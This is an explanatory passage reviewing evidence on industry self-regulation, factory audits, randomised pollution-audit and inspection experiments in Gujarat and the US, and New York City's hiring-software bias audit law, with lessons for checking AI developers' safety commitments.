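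By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that Responsible Care membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that the Clean Air Act classes as hazardous air pollutants. The law required firms to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined, so a firm with a high share gave up little by promising to pollute less and could join for the publicity. Equipment that removes such pollutants, for instance by burning them before the air leaves the plant, does little to prevent falls or tank explosions. This argument is reasonable, though installing new equipment could also lead managers to look at the rest of the plant.

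The 69% figure deserves caution. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the effect is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year, so the conclusion that the code helped depends on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had without it. The model puts this at 4.31, nearly four times the rate of non-members. For accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code, it gives 6.70, which can't be right because those accidents are a subset of all accidents. The data contain only 304 accidents in 14 years, about 126 of them at members' plants, so the estimates are likely to be imprecise.

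Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that looked similar in the records, and found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, but it relies less on one debatable instrument. The researchers value even this smaller effect at $180 million a year in avoided losses. The code probably prevented some accidents, but fewer than the 69% estimate implies.

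### Why accidents might fall when emissions don't

Both results can be true, because companies have more to gain from preventing explosions than from cutting toxic emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance premiums. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, and several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so cutting emissions often saved a company nothing.

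Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of prevention depends on managers' attention, and that workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Responsible Care could prompt some of that attention, because chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, plants audited themselves, and executives from leading firms pressed lagging firms at regional meetings. Cutting emissions usually means redesigning a process or buying treatment equipment, which takes money as well as attention.

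Almost nobody checked whether companies kept their promises, so q in the inequality S > q × d × P was close to zero, and so was the right-hand side. A company then keeps only the promises that cost it little or that it would profit from keeping (S near zero or negative). Better safety management is often such a promise, but a new emissions system seldom is.

Measurement may explain part of the difference. Deaths are hard to hide, but companies estimate and report their own emissions. If members reported more carefully than other firms, they would look dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox raise this possibility, but note that comparing each firm with itself over time should remove the bias if it stays constant.

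### Certification by outsiders

By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed independent certification. King and Lenox's research may have contributed to these changes. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits their work with a direct role in improving the programme, but Tuck is not a neutral source, because King taught there.

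The poor results on pollution therefore come from a period when the code required no outside checks, so they aren't evidence against the certified version. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines the later period by comparing accidents at 1,460 facilities, some owned by members and some by other firms, before and after 2005. This kind of comparison can't easily separate the effect of certification from that of the new management system, because members adopted both within a few years. If certifiers only confirm that a plan exists, as the voluntary checks of the 1990s did, a company can pass without becoming any safer.

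### What carries over to AI companies

AI safety frameworks leave companies similar discretion, and the contrast between accidents and emissions suggests that companies are more likely to keep unchecked promises that serve their own interests. Protecting model weights is somewhat like preventing explosions, because a developer whose weights are stolen loses a valuable asset. Delaying a release to test whether the model helps people build biological weapons is more like cutting emissions, because the developer bears the burden and nearly all the benefit goes to others. If outsiders can check only a few promises, they should probably start with those that mainly benefit others.

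Adverse selection matters less when only a few companies are involved. A mediocre chemical firm could go unnoticed among 160 members, but journalists and researchers already watch each leading AI developer closely. A large developer also suffers more from damage to the industry's reputation, which gives it a reason to hold its rivals to the code. On the other hand, Nash found that codes tend to appear in industries that sell mainly to other manufacturers, where the public doesn't distinguish one company from another. Many people use AI products directly and know them by name, so a developer may hope to gain customers from a rival's scandal.

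The US nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent for a small group of companies. Its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the small number of companies and the limited competition between them, and partly to the government regulator behind the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and the White House accord of 2026 has no regulator behind it.

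Researchers needed the Toxic Release Inventory to discover that Responsible Care wasn't reducing emissions. The law behind the inventory had required thousands of factories, members or not, to report their releases of the same chemicals every year since before the code began. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no equivalent of the inventory, so it could take much longer for anyone to notice that a framework had changed nothing.

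## Garment factories, from supplier codes to the inspections after Rana Plaza

Unlike chemical makers, who wrote Responsible Care for themselves, clothing and shoe brands wrote codes of conduct mainly for the outside factories that supply them, then sent auditors to check whether the factories complied. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) reports that in the mid-2000s Nike had about 24,000 employees, while more than 600,000 people made its products in over 800 factories in 51 countries. Brands like Nike don't run these factories, but they get much of the blame when something goes wrong in them.

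After scandals over child labour and dangerous workplaces, brands required their suppliers to follow codes of conduct. Many producing countries could barely enforce their own labour laws, so the brands' auditors became the main check on many factories. Critics thought that these private audits displaced government inspectors and unions, and that their real purpose was to protect brands from lawsuits and bad press. Defenders saw the audits as a substitute for enforcement that weak governments weren't providing.

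Many brands hired commercial auditing firms. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes how one of the largest worked. A team of up to five people visited the factory, either unannounced or after several weeks' notice, and marked each possible violation on a list yes or no. The list had 28 health and safety items: seven on emergency problems such as locked exits, five on fire safety, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. It had no group of items on whether the building was structurally sound.

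A factory that sold to several brands had to satisfy several codes, some of which specified exactly where to hang the fire extinguishers. Suppliers told Locke and colleagues that they moved the extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

### Years of audits at Nike's suppliers

Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) used Nike's factory audits from 1998 to 2005 to find out whether monitoring improved working conditions. Nike had put a lot of money and staff into monitoring, but monitoring alone seemed to produce only limited results. Conditions improved significantly where suppliers also got better at scheduling their work and raising quality and efficiency.

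This is plausible, because bad management causes some violations. A factory that plans its orders badly may need illegal overtime to meet its deadlines, and an auditor who records the overtime does not fix the planning.

The study included no unaudited factories for comparison, so it can't show how much worse conditions might have been without the audits. Nike may also have worked most closely with suppliers that were already well run, which would make the extra help look more effective than it was.

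### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian certification company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the non-profit that wrote the standard.

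Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that SA8000 covers nine areas, including health and safety. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers, and Short and colleagues call these clear violations of the standard. The fatal defects were therefore within the audit's scope.

RINA said in a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website that the factory had complied when auditors visited about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If either account is right, the auditors saw a safer factory than the one that burned. But RINA's explanation is more plausible for the locked doors than for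 the barred windows, because a factory is less likely to add bars in the two months after a visit. The auditors may have missed the bars or accepted them.

The factory had also been audited earlier. Its main customer, the German retailer KiK, said in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent auditor had checked it four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained. KiK said it then placed its orders in good faith. If the auditors were wrong, the clean reports probably did some harm, because they gave the one company with real influence over the factory a reason to stop worrying.

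Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* reports that a former president of the local industrial estate blamed the fire on sabotage. The workers needed a way out even if he was right.

### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Seven months later, on 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka in Bangladesh and killed 1,135 people, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). It housed five garment factories. Nagashima (2024) explains in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* that the building had permission for commercial use but had been illegally altered.

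A few months before the collapse, the German company TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, one of the five factories in the building, using the procedures of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a business association's auditing scheme. TÜV Rheinland said afterwards that these procedures did not cover fire and building safety. If so, its staff could have followed them fully and still missed the defect that killed people. The audit also covered only one tenant of a building that was dangerous as a whole.

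The audit's narrow scope doesn't excuse all of its alleged failures. Complainants say it also missed child labour and restrictions on trade unions, which a social audit is supposed to find. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* reports that the auditors described the building's construction quality as good, although nobody had asked them to assess its structure. A buyer reading that could easily have assumed that an engineer had checked. ECCHR is a legal group that campaigns for auditors to face liability, but the auditor itself admitted that the scope was narrow.

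The two disasters call for different remedies. At Ali Enterprises, a surprise visit or more careful auditors might have found the locked exits. At Rana Plaza, more frequent social audits would have made little difference, because d, the chance that a check finds the problem, was close to zero for a structural defect.

The customer usually decided what a garment factory audit covered. One auditor, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the industry goes "as far as the brands want us to go". Outside assessors at AI companies can face similar limits. A sensible precaution is to list the ways people could die before writing the checklist, and to state in the report which ones nobody examined.

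### How much depends on the auditor

Even within an audit's scope, the result depends partly on who conducts it. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one auditing firm between 2004 and 2009, and compared different teams' audits of the same factory. The firm said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending tougher auditors to worse factories.

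An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The count changed with the team and the payer:

| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

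More experienced auditors also found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors found only slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

A returning auditor may look for the same problems as last time or may have become friendly with the managers. The data can't separate these explanations. New auditors may also record trivial faults that a returning auditor sensibly ignores, so a higher count isn't always more accurate. The result on who pays is consistent with randomised experiments, which test it more directly.

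These effects are modest. In the researchers' model they multiply, so an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, would record about 17% fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the brand. It would still record more than five of the average 6.5. But a locked fire exit counts the same as a fault in the toilets, so a small drop in the total matters a great deal if the unrecorded violation is the locked exit.

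Auditors also recorded fewer violations with each visit, and 2.8 fewer at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. The decline may reflect progress, but it could also mean that managers had learned what auditors look for, which the auditors' own counts can't rule out.

### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, many brands, most of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. The Accord differed from earlier audits at nearly every step.

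1. The brands signed a binding contract. Unions were parties to it and could take a brand to arbitration for breaking its promises.
2. Engineers who were independent of the brands and the factories inspected the buildings for structural, fire and electrical hazards.
3. The Accord published the inspection reports for each factory by name, so buyers and workers could read them.
4. Each factory got a repair plan with deadlines, and inspectors came back to check the work.
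5. If a factory refused to take part or make repairs, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

The last step made refusal much more expensive. Suppose a factory sells equal amounts to five brands. If one brand leaves over the factory's fire exits, the factory loses a fifth of its sales and may be able to replace them. If four of the brands have signed the Accord and all leave, it loses four-fifths. The engineers also raised d for the kind of defect that the social audits at Rana Plaza had left out, and a brand that kept buying from a dangerous factory could no longer claim that it didn't know about the danger.

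Accounts differ on who paid for the repairs. Short and colleagues write that the brands agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety improvements. Nagashima reports that, with some exceptions, the factories paid for them. If Nagashima is right, the brands got safer suppliers largely at the factories' expense, though the factories kept their customers.

Even a serious inspection scheme tends to cover the hazards of the last disaster first. The Accord started a pilot scheme to inspect boilers, which its programme had not covered, only after one exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*.

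A group of North American companies, including Walmart and Target, set up a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. In both schemes, the pressure came from a fairly small number of large buyers. An AI developer sells to a very large number of customers, who would find it much harder to act together. Governments and a few big corporate customers could perhaps demand inspections in their contracts, but they would have to be willing to go without the product if the developer refused.

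### Pay and working conditions after Rana Plaza

In *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) estimated how the whole response to the disaster affected garment workers. They used six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey, from 2003 to 2016, so their data came directly from workers rather than from factories or inspectors.

Their method adds a control group to the before-and-after comparison. Four districts contain the vast majority of the export factories, so foreign pressure should have mattered most there. In an invented example, conditions in those districts improve by 9 points for garment workers and by 3 for other workers, a gap of 6. Elsewhere in the country they improve by 4 and 3, a gap of 1. The estimated effect of foreign pressure is 6 − 1 = 5 points. The second subtraction removes the effect of anything that helped garment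 workers throughout Bangladesh.

Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a worker from the middle of the old distribution to above about 79% of it. Wages rose by about 10%. If a few large employers had been holding wages below the competitive level, they could afford to improve both pay and conditions. Otherwise, economists might have expected wages to fall, because employers sometimes have to pay extra for unpleasant or dangerous jobs and can stop when the jobs improve.

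The wage result is fragile. An earlier version of the study found that women's wages had fallen by 20% by 2016 and the share of women with written contracts had dropped by 19 percentage points, according to a summary by Evidensia, a database of research on sustainability standards. The researchers then thought that employers had recovered the cost of better conditions by paying women less. Both versions used the same survey rounds, but the earlier one compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries, as the researchers explained in a column for VoxEU. Changing the control group turned a large loss into a gain, so it is best not to rely on either number.

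The improvement in conditions doesn't show how much the Accord achieved, either, because brands also became more reluctant to let suppliers subcontract to small factories, and the government raised the minimum monthly wage for the least skilled garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka. The index of working conditions combines sick leave, maternity leave, contracts, injuries, hazards and harassment, so it can rise a lot even if no building becomes less likely to collapse.

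### A randomised trial of safety committees

A new Bangladeshi law required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a trial, run with 29 foreign buyers, that tested what happened when they enforced this law on their suppliers. The trial used an Alliance programme and covered 84 factories. The buyers pressed 41 of them, chosen at random, to comply.

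Compliance with the law improved significantly in those factories. Physical safety and workers' awareness of safety also improved, though VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* describes the overall gain in safety as small. Boudreau found no negative effect on wages, employment or productivity. Random assignment makes these results better evidence on economic effects than the disputed wage estimates. But they concern a committee, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory's foundations, so they don't show whether the Accord's structural repairs led to job losses.

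The gains came from factories with better managers. Factories with worse managers did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This fits what Locke and colleagues saw at Nike's suppliers, where monitoring worked best alongside better management. Outside pressure may not make a badly run factory safer until the factory gets help or loses its customers.

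## Randomised tests of audits and inspections in Gujarat and California

Short and colleagues found that garment auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory paid them, but had no separate record of each factory's actual number of violations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that did include a separate check. The researchers changed how some auditors were hired and paid, then sent other people to measure the same pollution again.

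### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each heavily polluting plant had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

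Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. This was true even though auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

Many auditors were paid too little to have taken all the required samples. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 per audit on average. Plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

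### The audit experiment

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers judged subject to the audit rule. Most were textile factories. By lottery, 233 plants came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
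2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

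To score an auditor, the researchers took each reading and calculated

(auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings,

and then averaged the results. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different pollutants on one scale. In an invented example, an auditor reports 140 units of dust, the re-check finds 240, and the standard deviation is 200, so the score is −0.5.

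One such gap proves little, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day. But honestly reported readings would be too high about as often as too low, so the average gap would be close to zero.

### What the re-checks exposed

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, the auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the re-checks.

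The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 73% of plants just under it, at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the re-checks did not. The re-checks would have clustered there too if plants were cleaning up only as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the engineers found, which makes little sense if they were only lowering bad readings. Many auditors were probably making up a passing number without measuring anything.

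Duflo and colleagues found that nearly 70% of the average gap disappeared among plants under the new rules. Plants may have cleaned up for the audit, but that can't easily explain this difference, because both groups knew their audit dates in advance.

At plants under the old system, the engineers found 56% of readings across all the pollutants within the legal limits. The auditors' figure was about 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

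### Was it the auditors or their incentives?

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The new rules therefore did more than attract honest auditors, since the same firms were willing to write inaccurate reports for clients who had chosen and paid them.

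It is harder to tell which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if, for example, a regulator paid auditors from a common fund but still let companies choose them.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other new rules, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been drifting down, but it jumped by 0.257 standard deviations when the bonus began. The other plants' reports showed no such jump. The timing suggests that the bonus caused the jump, though something else could have changed at the same time.

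The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. When the engineers began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had one of these plants re-checked reported more accurately at the others, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. The researchers estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. The average auditor therefore made no more profit from honest work than from skipping the measurements, and needed another reason to take them. They also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. A common fund does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings.

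### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. They left out plants that were also receiving extra inspections in a separate experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and most of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

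For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the legal limit was 30 and the average in the re-checks was 191. A plant could cut its reading by 43 and still be far over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could also be due to chance.

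The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's penalties may explain why. When its own inspectors found readings up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power or water in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a much more serious threat to extreme polluters than to plants slightly over the limit, which could expect a letter or a citation.

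The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are real, since those plants had bad records and other samples from them were also high. The new rules probably reduced pollution, but there is stronger evidence that they made auditors more honest.

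The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at about $7,300. The cost includes only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the reform, because the engineers who re-check the audits could eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's government later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national rules for environmental audits, introduced in 2025, assign auditors to projects at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, and bar auditors who have financial ties to the company. But Mongabay India notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest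 over who pays the auditor, and leave fees to later guidelines. A company that pays its auditor has less influence if it didn't choose that auditor, but nobody has tested this arrangement on its own.

### Twice as many inspections

The same four researchers also tested whether Gujarat's own inspectors could reduce pollution by visiting plants more often. A lottery assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Each of the 481 was due at least one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three extra visits a year. Teams from the regulator, each with an engineer and a scientist, made the visits.

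Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that inspections roughly doubled but compliance increased only slightly. The audit reform didn't clearly raise compliance either, but it got the worst polluters to pollute less, which the extra inspections were badly suited to doing.

The researchers attribute this to officials already aiming their visits at the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the most suspect plants might get ten. The extra visits had to go to randomly chosen plants, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits officials planned themselves.

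Suppose 10 plants out of 100 are dirty enough for the regulator to shut down. Fifty random visits will reach about five of them. If officials were already watching all ten closely, those five visits add little, and the other 45 go to plants that would get a mild penalty at most. In the inequality S > q × d × P, q is the chance of a check and P is the loss from exposure. Most of the extra visits raised q for plants with a small P.

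To estimate the value of the officials' judgement, the researchers modelled how officials chose plants to inspect and fitted the model to data from the experiment. In the model, an inspection targeted by officials cuts pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure is less certain than the finding that extra visits had little effect, because it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the random assignment.

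As J-PAL points out, discretion also lets officials choose targets to suit personal goals, and rules exist partly to prevent that. In Gujarat, the gain from letting officials choose seems to have outweighed this risk. But Duflo and colleagues found that the officials had poor information about which plants were polluting, and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More accurate audits could help if officials used them to decide which plants to inspect.

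### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces for inspection at random rather than in response to an accident or a bad year.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched each of 409 of the randomly inspected workplaces with a similar one that was eligible for inspection but that the agency had not picked. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, as the US Department of Labor's review of the study explains. Even random selection can leave chance differences between groups in a sample of this size, and the matching reduced them.

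Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures are right, the average cost per injury was about 19% lower (0.74 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.81), so the inspections may have prevented the more serious injuries in particular. But a few expensive claims can change total costs a lot, so the 26% figure is probably less reliable than the 9%.

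The researchers found no effect on firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. This is good evidence that inspections don't seriously damage businesses, although a study of 818 workplaces could miss a small loss. All the firms in the sample had a single plant, according to Harvard's 2012 summary of the study. A large company might respond differently, by spreading an inspector's advice to its other sites or by treating the inspection as a matter for that site alone.

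Levine also told the committee that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. A few hundred firms in one state are weak evidence for a figure that large, and a larger study by the same researchers suggests more caution.

### A larger trial with a smaller effect

The larger study covered 13,251 workplaces across the United States, all on a list of especially dangerous sites kept by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety agency. OSHA chose which ones to inspect by lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the research, summarises the results.

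Workplaces that the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over the year of the inspection and the next three years. About 80% of them were inspected, and for those the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time.

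This suggests that the original 9% is too high as a general estimate. But the two studies cover different injuries and workplaces, so both could be right. The federal figure may also be too low, because 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway. As a crude correction, dividing the 3% by the gap in inspection rates (80% minus 24%) gives about 5%. Arnold Ventures warns that such corrections are difficult, because the later inspections had less time to take effect.

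Even the smaller effect may be worth paying for. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if each one prevented 0.8 serious injuries, OSHA spent about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. The federal trial also found no significant effect on businesses.

### Publicising violations

Since 2009, OSHA's policy has been to issue a press release when it fines a workplace at least $40,000. It sends the release to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used that cutoff to study whether the publicity changed other employers' behaviour.

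His method assumes that a violation leading to a $41,000 fine is usually much like one leading to a $39,000 fine, although only the first gets a press release. If employers near the first workplace then improve more than employers near the second, the publicity is the likely reason. Near the cutoff, this comparison comes close to a randomised trial, as long as officials don't adjust fines to put particular companies on one side.

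Johnson found that other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries after a press release. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one release did. A release can have this much effect because a news story can reach every employer in the area, while an inspector visits one workplace at a time.

Press releases still depend on inspections, despite the 210 figure. OSHA has to inspect a workplace before it has anything to announce, and a release would not deter employers who knew that inspectors weren't coming. The estimate is also for fines near $40,000, so news about a trivial fault might have much less effect.

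The evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid trouble with their own workers, who might make costly demands if they read that a nearby employer had endangered its staff. Weaker unions and struggling local news might make press releases less effective, according to an article by the American Economic Association. In the article, Johnson suggests that social media could spread news of such dangers where local newspapers have declined.

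### The results side by side

| Study | What varied | Who was checked | Main effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues on audits | Who chose and paid the auditor; re-checks; later a bonus for accuracy | 473 plants in Gujarat | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Several changes at once; two years; a few very dirty plants affect the pollution estimate |
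| Duflo and colleagues on inspections | Number of inspections, with the extra ones at random | 960 plants in Gujarat | Slightly better compliance | The value of targeting comes from a model |
| Levine and colleagues | Random choice for inspection | 409 workplaces in California and 409 matched ones | 9% fewer injuries; 26% lower compensation costs; no detected loss of jobs or sales | Single-plant firms in one state |
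| The federal trial described by Arnold Ventures | Lottery for inspection | 13,251 dangerous US workplaces | 3% to 4% fewer serious injuries | Not quite statistically significant; some of the comparison group got inspections too |
| Johnson | Press release or none, near a cutoff in the size of the fine | US workplaces other than the one fined | One release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections | Not a lottery; depends on local news and on workers' reactions |

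### What makes a check effective

In Gujarat, auditors who depended on the plants for work had passed pollution levels that an honest audit would have failed, even though the auditors had to be licensed and could serve each client only for a limited time. Requiring auditors to be qualified or to change clients periodically is therefore a weak substitute for changing who chooses and pays them. A regulator who copies the reform should also copy the re-checks, because the experiment does not show that the other parts would work without them.

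In the two Gujarat experiments, random selection worked well for checking auditors but badly for choosing which plants to inspect. The two kinds of check have different purposes. Re-checks are meant to show how honest an auditor is in general and to make every report risky to falsify, so auditors must not be able to predict which reports will be re-checked. Inspections are meant to find and stop the worst polluters, and officials who know something about the plants can do that better than random selection can. A sensible scheme would use random re-checks and targeted inspections, and could add some random inspections so that officials find plants they had wrongly assumed were clean.

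In the audit experiment, plants cut their pollution mainly where an honest report could lead to closure rather than a milder penalty. Honest audits of a company that faces no real penalty might record its violations accurately but lead it to fix few of them.

Publicity can make up for some of this, because workers and customers can react even when the regulator doesn't. If auditors report their findings only to a company's board, as envisaged in the White House accord of September 2026, the company's rivals learn nothing from them and lose one reason to improve.

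### Would this work for AI developers?

Some of the Gujarat reform would be easy to copy. Outside evaluators of AI models sometimes depend on developers for money, and a common fund could pay them instead. Random assignment is harder, because it needs many auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 firms competed for work that took about three days per plant each year. An auditor of an AI developer may need months to learn how the company works, and changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing.

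They also note that an auditor's reputation may matter more in a market with only a few firms, which could keep auditors honest even when clients pay them. But they think the recent history of American finance shows that reputation isn't enough without a regulator. AI auditing firms have hardly any track record, so they have little reputation to protect.

The effects would also be very hard to measure with so few developers. Even the federal safety trial, with more than 13,000 workplaces, couldn't quite establish a reduction of 3% to 4%.

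Publicity may not have the effect that Johnson found either, because a press release changes behaviour at many other workplaces and the frontier AI industry has only a few. But AI developers compete hard for skilled staff, who can leave if they think their employer is careless. If publicity works because employers fear their workers' reactions, it could work quite well on these companies.

Re-checks may be the easiest part to transfer, because one developer runs many tests on each model. An outside team could repeat a random 20% of them on the same version of the model, without telling the developer in advance which ones. AI models' answers vary from run to run, as pollution does from day to day, so a single mismatch would mean little. But if the developer's results consistently made the model look safer than the repeats did, that would be hard to explain innocently. Re-checks would work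 only for reproducible results, and they could not show whether the developer had left out an important test.

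## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an outsider has audited it for bias in the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms. This is a rare case in which companies have had to make outside audits of their AI systems public for long enough that researchers could study the results, although bias in a résumé filter is a very different problem from AI that helps someone build a biological weapon.

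### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, categorise or recommend people, and that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially" narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

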